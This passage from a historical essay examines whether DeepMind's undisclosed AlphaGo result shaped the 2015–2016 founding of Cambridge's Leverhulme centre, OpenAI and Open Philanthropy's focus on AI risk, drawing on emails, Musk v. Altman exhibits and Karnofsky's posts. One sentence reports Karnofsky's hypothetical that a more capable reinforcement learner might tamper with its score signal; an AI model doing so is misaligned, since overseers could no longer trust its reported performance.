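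If the Board was hesitating between Cambridge and a rival bid, private news about Go might still have persuaded it to choose Cambridge, and without the grant there might have been no centre. The dates don't rule this out, but the Board had other reasons to choose Cambridge. It had asked for bold bids on any topic. AI was in the news, and Ian Goldin, who directed one of the centre's partners, described research on its long-term effects as "growing rapidly and gaining international attention and funding".

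Cambridge's bid may also have stood out because a philosopher led it and a humanities centre supported it. When the Trust opened its second competition, it said that many first-round bids had leaned heavily towards the physical and life sciences and that it hoped for more from the humanities and social sciences. If the Board already felt that way in 2015, it had a reason to favour Cambridge unrelated to Go.

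A referee's report or minutes that mentioned AlphaGo would change this assessment. Without such a record, the claim that the match influenced the Trust fails because there is no known route by which it could have done so.

### Why some sources give 2016

Sources often date the centre's founding to a year after the decision to fund it. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a University of Cambridge case study written for a national assessment of research, gives 2016 as the year of foundation in its opening summary and later dates the Leverhulme grant to 2015. Price's account for the European Philosophy of Science Association puts the launch in October 2016.

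These dates are correct for the opening but misleading about causes. Dating the centre's founding to October 2016 would put it about seven months after Lee Sedol's defeat. Of the five announcements dated earlier, three would then seem to follow both matches, and only OpenAI's would remain in the undisclosed period. The centre would look like a clear response to AlphaGo, founded by academics who had watched the games in March and had it running by the autumn.

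The word "launch" adds to the confusion because people used it for both events. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, dated 4 December 2015, says the centre "has been launched this week". At that point it had money and a director, but no executive director or research staff of its own.

Other winners of the same competition show that the delay was ordinary. Liverpool's centre held its opening event in July 2017, about nineteen months after the award, according to the University of Liverpool's *Leverhulme Centre for Functional Material Design launches* (2017). The University of Dundee (2019) wrote that its forensic science centre won its funding in 2016, although the Trust had announced the award in 2015. AlphaGo is an unlikely reason for founding a forensic science centre, so the usual gap between winning a grant and spending it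 is enough to explain the wrong year.

Cambridge also opened its centre roughly when it had planned to. On the day of the announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that an executive director would start in October and that research posts would probably begin in April 2017. Stephen Cave became executive director on 4 July 2016, about three months early. The first postdoctoral researcher listed in the Cambridge case study, Rune Nyrup, started on 1 April 2017, as planned. Cave may have started early partly because of excitement about AlphaGo, but his new employer's eagerness and his old employer's notice period would explain the three months just as well.

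### Projects and hires after the matches

The matches were more likely to have influenced how the centre spent its money. Most of the staff had yet to arrive in March 2016, and the people choosing them and planning the projects would all have known about the games in Seoul. But there is no evidence here that they would have chosen differently without the matches.

The scale of the programme changed little. In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities. Price later counted ten projects, most of which employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. The centre gained other funders, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, but the Leverhulme award still made up most of its funding. Cambridge's case study doesn't connect the other funders' grants with public interest in AlphaGo, though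 that interest might have made them more generous.

The subjects changed more. At the announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. Price's later list includes projects on aligning AI with human values, making machine learning fair and interpretable, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. Neither democracy nor storytelling appears in the 2015 announcements, so the staff may have added them after the matches, though neither subject has any particular connection with Go.

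If AlphaGo influenced the Centre's work, the most likely example is the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that a team led by the philosopher of science Marta Halina opened in April 2019. It required programs to cope with unexpected changes in their surroundings, as simple animals can. The Centre had planned to compare kinds of intelligence since 2015, and the competition opened three years after the games in Seoul, though such a test would be a natural response to seeing a program master a single game with fixed rules.

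The case study lists seven researchers. Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Halina and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova were all working at Cambridge before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Cave, Nyrup and Karina Vold came after both matches, Vold in October 2017. AlphaGo may have encouraged one of these three to apply, or made a selection panel keener on a certain kind of candidate. Application letters or interview notes from 2016 and 2017 might show such an effect.

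## Emails and court exhibits: the founding of OpenAI

Unlike the Leverhulme Trust, which had no known way to learn of the secret result, OpenAI had an obvious one through Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, while the result was still secret, with Sutskever as research director. Whether his double role mattered depends on what OpenAI's founders had decided before October and what they wrote to one another afterwards. Much of that correspondence is now public because two of the founders fell out.

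Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the laboratory's non-profit mission. Many early emails became public before the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. During the trial, *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits released from 29 April to 1 May. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*).

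### The plan of May and June 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman proposed that some sort of non-profit hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

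Nobody had decided anything yet, but the aim, the rival and the non-profit had all been mentioned 133 days before Fan Hui's first game. The idea may be slightly older. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, had consulted Altman about leaving the payments company Stripe. Brockman's *My path to OpenAI* reports that Altman told him then that YC had been thinking about an AI lab. Brockman doesn't date the conversation, but it came before June.

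On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan in five parts:

- Mission: to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement".
- Staff: seven to ten people to begin with, in a spare YC building in Mountain View.
- Governance: a foundation would own the technology. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it where that wasn't obvious. Researchers would get salaries and YC shares, so that their income didn't depend on what they built.
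- Musk's part: perhaps a monthly visit to talk to the researchers, or at least public support to help with recruiting.
- Regulation: a public letter on the constraints that AI needed, which Altman would hold back until the laboratory was under way.

Musk replied "Agree on all" that night, 103 days before the Fan Hui match. OpenAI's two future co-chairs had now agreed to create a laboratory and had agreed on its purpose. They had no staff, and the plan did not specify a budget.

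### The summer dinner

Altman then brought together some people who might work there. Brockman recalls a dinner in Menlo Park with Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and a few others. They discussed how far off human-level AI seemed and what kind of organisation could make it beneficial. They thought the organisation had to be a non-profit at the cutting edge of research, which meant hiring some of the best researchers in the world. As Brockman remembers it, they thought building such a laboratory from scratch was "not obviously impossible". Altman drove him back to San Francisco afterwards, and Brockman volunteered to work on the project full-time, starting the next day.

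Brockman has given two dates for this dinner. *My path to OpenAI*, which he wrote about a year after leaving Stripe, places the dinner about a month after a telephone call in June, so in July. In a later post, he put it in August. Both months are well before the match, so the discrepancy doesn't matter here. Brockman described the dinner again at the trial and added that Musk arrived an hour late, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

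Some later accounts also trace the idea for OpenAI to the dinner, including Haikara's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, an interview with Sutskever for his old university. But the emails show that Altman and Musk had agreed on the idea weeks earlier. These accounts therefore date OpenAI's origin a month or two too late, which puts it closer to the AlphaGo matches but still before them.

By the end of the summer, the project had a purpose, two prominent backers and one full-time organiser. Sutskever had come to dinner but had not agreed to leave Google.

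### Money, structure and staff in the autumn

The firm commitments came later, mostly in the undisclosed period. In October Altman suggested to Musk that they start with a commitment of $100 million. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" and doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything, since Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before anything dangerous was released. Musk wanted to settle the governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The Verge gives only the month for this exchange, so it could have happened before or after the Fan Hui match.

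Brockman took a group of prospective researchers to Napa, north of San Francisco. The page for a 2026 podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, credits this trip with producing the technical plan that OpenAI followed for a decade. According to Summify's machine-generated summary of the interview, Sutskever went too, and the trip took place before any official offers. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman remembered writing the plan down in November 2015. It had three steps: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, and gradually learn more complicated things.

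Any group of machine learning researchers could have made reinforcement learning its first step that autumn without knowing about AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, and DeepMind had already published its work on the Atari program, which learned this way. The choice could look like AlphaGo's influence because AlphaGo used the same method when its networks played each other, and the group included a man who had worked on AlphaGo.

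On 20 November Altman proposed a board of Musk, Sutskever and himself for "YC AI", a Delaware non-profit. Musk wanted independence from YC and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. Two days later Brockman sent him a draft announcement and the template for the first official job offers, with a salary of $175,000. Musk replied that evening that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wrote that they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

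In another November email, Musk called for an independent non-profit and offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla to work on it. He suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman preferred "Axon" or a name connected with Alan Turing.

The founders were still arguing about the legal form, the name and the money six weeks after Fan Hui lost. In Brockman's account, everyone at the dinner saw that the organisation had to be a non-profit, but what Musk wrote in November suggests the question was less settled.

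### The announcement and the expected counteroffers

OpenAI filed its articles of incorporation on 8 December. Musk and Altman spent that morning rewriting the opening paragraphs of the announcement. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

The last exchanges took place on Friday 11 December, as NIPS, the main annual machine learning conference, was ending in Montreal. At 11:30 a.m. Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" the next day to everyone joining OpenAI. He added that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people at NIPS". He asked to raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12:15 Altman answered: "yes committed committed. just gave his word." Twenty minutes later he wrote that the news would go out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time.

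A 2016 magazine article, *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, says rival companies made offers so large that Musk and Altman had to delay the announcement. The emails of 11 December show alarm about offers still to come, but no postponement. Both accounts could be right if other companies had made offers earlier in the week. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the recruits, told the magazine that the offers were two or three times his market value and made him more inclined to join OpenAI.

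| Date in 2015 | Settled by then | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman's idea of a laboratory to rival Google | Whether Musk would take part |
| 24 June | Mission, and Musk's agreement to the plan | Money, staff, legal form |
| July or August | Brockman's full-time work on the project | Which researchers would join |
| October | A proposed sum of $100 million | Musk's terms for giving it |
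| 22 November | First offer letters, a public figure of $1 billion | Name, legal form, Sutskever |
| 8 December | Incorporation as a non-profit | Sutskever |
| 11 December | Sutskever's promise to join | |

### Google and DeepMind as the motive

The founders' reason for wanting a new laboratory hardly changed between May and December. Altman didn't want Google to be first. Musk wanted an alternative to DeepMind, and told the new staff on launch day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well". OpenAI put this more politely in its announcement, where it said that when human-level AI comes within reach, a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

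Musk gave a more personal account at the trial. He testified that OpenAI essentially came about because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. Fortune (2026) described him as attributing the entire story of OpenAI to that one insult. The released emails from 2015 don't mention the insult. It may well have happened and angered him, but he was recalling it eleven years later in a lawsuit about OpenAI's purpose. Altman had also written about Google in May 2015 without any such insult to prompt him.

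This is good evidence that DeepMind's position helped cause OpenAI's founding. By the spring of 2015 Google owned DeepMind, whose declared aim was general AI, and employed many of the leading researchers elsewhere in the company. Altman and Musk could see that without any news about Go. The Fan Hui match can't have given them the idea, because Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to it before the match began.

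Musk was already worried about DeepMind before the match, although the released emails first name it in November, after the match. Altman wrote "Google" in May, so someone could argue that secret news of the match turned a general worry about Google into a particular one about DeepMind. However, R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) describes an earlier "safety council" that Page agreed to set up with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, with Page, Demis Hassabis, the Google executive Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk thought it "basically bullshit". The timeline puts this before Musk approached President Obama about AI in May 2015. The "one ring" remark also concerns who would control advanced AI, and DeepMind could have wanted sole control regardless of how well its program played Go.

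### When Sutskever agreed to join, and why

Sutskever decided to join OpenAI on 11 December 2015, or at least made a promise that day that Altman trusted. Brockman's testimony closely matches the emails. He said Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver, until he agreed by text message as the launch approached (courtroom report, Local News Matters). Musk also claimed a central role in the recruitment, and had already described in a 2023 podcast how hard he worked to win Sutskever over (Fortune, 2023). Both men may have worked hard to recruit him, and their disagreement about the credit doesn't affect the date.

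Local News Matters reported that Sutskever came from Google DeepMind, but he told Haikara that he had been very happy on the Google Brain team, a separate research group at Google. He had contributed to AlphaGo from outside DeepMind, so he may not have followed the match day by day. Because he was an author on the AlphaGo paper, he would still have known the result by mid-November, a month before he agreed to join OpenAI.

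The match therefore passes the first two tests for Sutskever, because he decided after he could have known of it and his authorship is a very clear channel. Of the foundings dated here, only OpenAI's both fell in the undisclosed period and had a documented insider among the people deciding.

The third test is whether he would have decided differently without the match. The sources that report his decision do not connect it with AlphaGo. He told Haikara that leaving was "an extremely difficult decision", because Brain was doing very well and he would have risked nothing by staying. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Evidence from the time also supports a very large offer. In February 2016, Brockman wondered to Musk what would happen if Google threw "the numbers they threw at Ilya" at another researcher.

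Text messages from Sutskever to Brockman that came up at the trial suggest that he hesitated over colleagues as well as money. Sutskever worried that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and make the work stressful, and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it", as Lopatto and Lawler quoted him.

It is unclear which way AlphaGo would have pushed him. The result might have convinced him that powerful AI was closer than people thought and that a laboratory like OpenAI was urgent, or that Google was the best place in the world to do this kind of research and had the computers for it. An email he sent to Musk on 19 February 2016, three weeks after the paper came out, counts somewhat against the first possibility. He wrote that "[w]e can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and listed unsupervised learning, transfer learning and lifetime learning among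 the unsolved problems. He may still have shortened his forecasts dramatically without telling Musk, though Musk would have been eager to hear it.

He had also been part of the discussions since the summer dinner, so the match didn't draw him into them, though it might have swayed him when he was wavering in December.

### What Musk and Altman knew

Musk could have learned the secret from several sources. He had been an early investor in DeepMind, but Google's purchase of the company in 2014 should have ended his stake and any right to inside information. He knew Hassabis personally, as did Hoffman, whom Fortune (2015) named in launch week as one of the people behind OpenAI. By November Sutskever was discussing names for the laboratory with Altman and Brockman. None of this is evidence that anyone told Musk about Fan Hui.

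On 2 January 2016, 25 days before DeepMind disclosed the match, Hassabis wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He then objected to OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-source AI, calling the approach "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the letter to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever replied at some length about whether to publish research. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Neither Hassabis nor Sutskever mentioned Go. Hassabis was unlikely to share an embargoed result with a competitor who had just hired away one of its authors, so the letter makes it a little less likely that he had told Musk earlier.

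Altman had no known tie to DeepMind, but on 11 December he warned that the company was about to make counteroffers. He must have heard this from somebody who knew, or thought they knew, what DeepMind intended, most likely recruits it had approached in Montreal. Gossip from DeepMind was evidently reaching OpenAI's founders within a day, and a company trying to keep researchers has a reason to hint at its best unpublished work. Although the warning concerns salaries, it is the most suggestive evidence of a leak in the released documents.

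Musk and Altman could also have read Hassabis's public hint about Go, which Recode reported on 20 November, two days before Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. But the reason Musk gave at the time was how much Google and Facebook were spending.

Go does not appear in the emails from 2015 and 2016 that were public by the end of 2024, or in The Verge's descriptions of the exhibits. The first mention in the released emails is from July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google Brain for AlphaGo. In January 2018 Brockman cited AlphaGo to support the idea of having programs learn by competing with each other. By then AlphaGo was evidence about which research methods worked and how much hardware they needed.

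Musk's emails from November 2015 don't mention Go, but that doesn't show he hadn't heard about AlphaGo. On 22 February 2016 he wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that the company was "obviously making major progress". He didn't mention Go then either, though he must have known about the AlphaGo paper, which had been out for 26 days, and the Lee Sedol match, which was two weeks away.

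### Documents selected for a lawsuit

The lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* were arguing about whether OpenAI had broken promises to remain a non-profit, so they picked documents on control, money and corporate structure. An email about Fan Hui would have helped neither side, so one could exist that was never released.

The record for November 2015 is selective. OpenAI's website published Musk's email of 20 November, in which he preferred an ordinary company alongside a non-profit, under a heading about Musk questioning the non-profit structure. The court exhibits include his other November email, in which he calls for an independent non-profit. Either email alone would mislead a reader about what he wanted that month. Two passages in Musk's email of 19 February 2016 are also blacked out, one of them just before he turns to DeepMind's chances, so a mention of AlphaGo could be missing.

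Much of the founding also happened at dinner, in cars or by phone. Brockman's offer template followed a call with Musk, and nobody seems to have kept a record of the call. Brockman has kept a journal since 2010, which could cover the Napa trip and his conversations with Sutskever. But the entries that drew attention at the trial date from 2017, when the founders were fighting over control.

The documents are therefore much better evidence of what had happened by a given date than of what the founders didn't know. The case against the match as the origin of OpenAI rests on the date of Altman's proposal, which unreleased emails couldn't move past October. The claim that Musk and Altman were unaware of the result is much less secure, because unreleased emails could contradict it.

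### Existence, timing, pledges and recruitment

The match is unlikely to have affected whether OpenAI came to exist, but it could have. The idea, the mission and the main backers were in place by June, and Brockman was working full-time by the end of the summer. But Musk had not yet committed money in October, and projects of this kind often collapse at that stage. The match could have saved this one only if somebody told Musk about it and the news overcame his doubts. His recorded doubts were about governance, and the founders dealt with them by arguing that subject with him.

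AlphaGo could also have been necessary for OpenAI's founding if OpenAI needed Sutskever and he needed AlphaGo to make up his mind. Musk later called Sutskever "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful", as R&D World quoted, but this only partly supports the claim that OpenAI needed him, since Musk was talking about the laboratory's success. OpenAI had filed its papers and made other offers before Sutskever agreed to join, so it would probably have opened without him, though as a weaker laboratory. No known evidence supports the claim that he needed AlphaGo to decide.

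The founders chose to announce OpenAI at the end of a conference that most of their potential recruits were attending, and the threat of counteroffers gave them a reason not to wait over the weekend. Competition with DeepMind may therefore have determined the hour of the announcement. Nothing they wrote suggests they were trying to launch before *Nature* published a major DeepMind result soon afterward, though they would have had a motive to do so if they had known it was coming.

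The public pledge rose from $100 million to $1 billion while the match was undisclosed. The dates allow for private news of the match to have caused the increase, but Musk's own explanation is sufficient, and he was choosing a number for a press release. He eventually gave about $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), and Altman testified to contributing an initial $3.75 million himself. Even if news of the match did increase the pledge, Musk never gave most of the extra money.

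Rivalry with DeepMind affected recruitment costs. Brockman later wrote that the day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore all counteroffers. DeepMind would have wanted to keep good researchers even if it had not beaten a Go professional. Whether the Go win influenced Sutskever's own choice is unknown. He knew about it and had the opportunity to act on it, but there is no sign of what he made of it.

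AlphaGo is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's budget for the following years. In February 2016 Altman told Musk that they would need more than he had planned, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, alongside $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from others. That month Musk also urged the team to redouble its search for the best people and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. He put the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10 percent. The Fan Hui match was public by then and was the most famous thing DeepMind had done. It probably contributed to his sense of urgency, though he had been just as anxious about DeepMind's intentions in November.

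In late April, six weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, a *New York Times* journalist asked for Musk's reaction to Zuckerberg's public comments about Musk's fears of AI. Musk wrote to his chief of staff that AI's power should be widely distributed, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He cited a Microsoft chatbot as a recent example of how AI could go wrong.

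## A funder's published reasoning: Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley centre

Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley made their announcements after the Lee Sedol match, when AlphaGo was public knowledge. AlphaGo could therefore have influenced both without a leak, whereas OpenAI's case depends on one. The question is whether knowing about AlphaGo changed what the two organizations did.

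Open Philanthropy's staff published their reasoning while they were still deciding which causes to fund. The organisation, which now operates as Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Its staff judged possible causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much a funder could achieve). They posted updates on where each cause stood, which make it possible to date AI's rise through the rankings.

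### From a first investigation to a trial hire

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about AI risk in 2007, and for years he didn't think they justified spending money. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, objecting in part that engineers might build advanced AI as a "tool", which gives people information, rather than an "agent", which acts to reach a goal. He had also noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, and he guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

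In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a first investigation of the subject. They interviewed senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell in February and Tom Dietterich in April. That June his colleague Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* listed AI third among three leading candidates for funding, after biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). Berger expected AI to get less money than the other two and wasn't sure it deserved its place.

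Sixteen months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found the cause substantially more promising. He wanted to know whether so few people were working on it because there was good reason to think nothing needed doing yet, or because of neglect. He suspected neglect, and wrote that if he was right, "I hope to make this cause a priority".

Open Philanthropy's staff paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning the Puerto Rico conference. They sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised them on machine learning, to it. In a March 2015 post, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and described AI risk as "highly important and worthy of investment", but still ranked biosecurity higher. After Musk's gift, the staff were unsure what was left to fund, and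 they thought the field was too small to occupy a full-time specialist.

They then spent more time than planned on the Future of Life Institute's grants programme. According to Open Philanthropy's page about the grant, they told the institute around May to expect at least $1 million and settled the exact sum after the selection panel met in late June.

Their first full report on the cause, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (GiveWell, 2015), followed in August. The staff concluded that the risks were uncertain but plausible, and that the stakes were large enough to justify preparing. They had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing and found the published ones largely unconvincing. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, but that some could come sooner. The first question they listed for further research was whether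 anyone could get a better sense of how imminent advanced AI was.

In the August report, the staff were also unsure how quickly AI would go from below human ability to above it. They pointed out that chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. AlphaGo would soon provide a much faster example, since the best publicly known Go programs were still losing to a strong amateur in October 2015. Karnofsky did not make this comparison when he set out his case the following May, though it is one way the match could have changed Open Philanthropy's mind.

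On 17 September 2015, eighteen days before Fan Hui's first game, the staff posted GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). They had raised the priority of AI risk since the grant, were considering a full-time hire, and had begun working with a contractor who might fill the post. They explained that interest in the field and the number of projects were growing, so a specialist would now have enough to do.

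The following April, Open Philanthropy identified the contractor as Daniel Dewey. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and had been "highly involved" in running the latter's grants competition, according to Coefficient Giving. The trial hire, like the grant, therefore came out of the events that followed Puerto Rico.

In the September update, Open Philanthropy's staff hoped to settle the question of hiring an AI specialist within six months, which would have been by 17 March 2016. AlphaGo had not yet played a professional when they set that target, which fell two days after Lee Sedol's last game against it in Seoul on 15 March.

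| Date | Where AI risk stood | Who was to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Third of three leading candidates among catastrophic risks | General staff |
| March 2015 | Second tier, below biosecurity | General staff, with no specialist planned |
| September 2015 | Joint top priority among catastrophic risks, with biosecurity | Dewey on contract |
| April 2016 | Major priority for the whole organisation | Dewey full-time, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead for much of their time |

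AI risk moved up the list twice before the Fan Hui match and once afterwards.

### The decision of early 2016

AlphaGo could have affected only the last of these moves, and the date of that decision is uncertain. On the page about its later grant to Berkeley, Open Philanthropy referred to "our decision earlier this year" to make AI a major priority for 2016. If that is accurate, the staff decided between 1 January 2016 and the announcement on 29 April. *Nature* published the Fan Hui result on 27 January, so the staff more likely than not knew of it when they decided.

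It is harder to tell whether they had also seen the Lee Sedol match. In early May, Karnofsky wrote that the staff had spent "the last couple of months" discussing their plans for the cause with AI researchers, so they must have had plans by about early March. Open Philanthropy's web page *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) lists AI risk as one of two focus areas, and a bibliographic record dates it to 2 March, a week before the first game in Seoul. Dates on web pages are weak evidence, as the Future of Life Institute's site shows, and a focus area is a smaller commitment than a major priority. But both clues suggest that the decision was well advanced before the match began.

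Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2016) records a further grant of $100,000 to the institute in March 2016, the same month as an AlphaGo match. The grant's stated purpose was general support for the coming year, and the staff cited the institute's past work as the reason for it.

The April decision went further than the September plan. Open Philanthropy said in its annual review that a single specialist would not be enough, at least in the first year, so Karnofsky and Beckstead would both put significant time into AI. The staff accepted that this would leave the two men less time to choose other causes. They hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but set no such target for AI. Any effect AlphaGo had on the size of this commitment was on senior staff time.

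This is the best evidence that the match had an influence. Between September and April, Karnofsky became convinced that the cause needed his time as well as Dewey's. The review attributes the decision to "our investigations over the last few months", and those months include the publication in *Nature* and probably the games in Seoul.

### AlphaGo in the posts of May 2016

Karnofsky set out the reasoning in two posts on 6 May, 52 days after Lee's last game. In the first, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, under which a system or technology counts if it meets any one of these conditions:

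- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that leads to such a change.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is advanced enough to be the main cause of such a change.

A program that only plays Go meets none of them. It could matter to the argument only as a sign of how fast the field was moving or how widely its methods applied.

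Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. He thought this estimate was moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1 percent.

He began with expert surveys. In the one he found most useful, leading researchers gave the year by which they thought there was a 10 percent chance that machines could carry out most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave the survey little weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He also gave little weight to trends in computing power. By some estimates, computers could already match a brain's processing power, but that is little evidence of what anyone can get them to do.

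Karnofsky based most of his case on long discussions with three technical advisers: Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI. They considered whether progress in AI would require many specialised insights or a few general ones. Karnofsky thought either was possible, but that recent successes of deep learning had made the second more plausible. The advisers and three other young researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced. The list was not clearly long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a chance of 10 percent or more within twenty years.

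AlphaGo appears in the part about deep learning, in a list of recent progress that Dewey compiled. The list has four entries:

- In image recognition, the best team's error rate on a standard test fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015. A trained human's was 5.1 percent.
- In speech recognition, the error rate on a standard set of recordings fell from about 24 percent in 2011 to about 8 percent in 2015.
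- In Go, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui (in eight games out of ten, counting the informal ones), and an improved version beat Lee Sedol.
- Researchers were applying deep learning to more and more tasks, including Atari games, translation and describing images.

The Go entry says it is "debatable" whether the result should have counted as surprising or as a major leap, given how much money and hardware went into it. The programmer Petr Baudis had made a similar complaint on the Computer-go mailing list in January. The entry ends by counting AlphaGo as another case in which deep learning helped a program surpass the best humans in a particular domain. Karnofsky published Dewey's list as part of his own argument, so he presumably agreed with the reservation about the Go result.

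He mentioned Go twice more in the post, both times in passing. He cited playing Go and recognising images as activities that people associate with intuition and that deep learning does well. Later, while arguing that creativity may be easier to reproduce than it looks, he noted in brackets that commentators had called AlphaGo's play creative.

The second post, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the case for funding work on the risks. It does not mention AlphaGo. Karnofsky explained a safety problem using DeepMind's Atari player, which was older than AlphaGo's first match. He pointed out that a more capable system of the same kind might learn to tamper with the signal that reports its score.

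### What the argument would lose without Go

Removing the Go entry from Dewey's list would barely weaken the argument. Image and speech recognition would still show deep learning reaching human performance, and the fourth entry is better evidence of generality than a single game.

Karnofsky also named the findings that could have brought his estimate below 10 percent, mainly a longer or more varied list of open problems and lower estimates from his advisers. Surveys or hardware trends that pointed to a much later date would have mattered less, and he did not include a weaker showing by AlphaGo.

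However, the match could have influenced the argument through the advisers. They had been working on their list "over the past several months" and probably followed the games in Seoul closely. If AlphaGo had made them more optimistic about deep learning, their estimates would reflect that, and Karnofsky would have passed those estimates on without mentioning Go. He wrote that he couldn't share all the conversations behind his view, so outsiders can't check this.

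The AlphaGo match might also have changed what other researchers told Karnofsky, perhaps by making them readier to take the subject seriously. By early May the staff had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and had held 25, and they met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few researchers whom the staff thought likely to be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and Karnofsky said the conversations made his team only slightly more positive about plans it already had.

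The strongest evidence that the match had limited influence is a remark Karnofsky made in both posts. In the first, he wrote that without his view about the next twenty years, AI risk "would probably still be a focus area", though not so high a priority. Even if AlphaGo was the whole reason for the 10 percent figure, which is far more than the posts support, Open Philanthropy would probably still have funded work on AI risk without the match. It would have had Dewey, or somebody like him, working on it, and less of Karnofsky's time.

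### Karnofsky's retrospective and its silence on AlphaGo

Four months later, on 6 September 2016, Karnofsky posted a summary of how he had come to change his mind. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) links to a much longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

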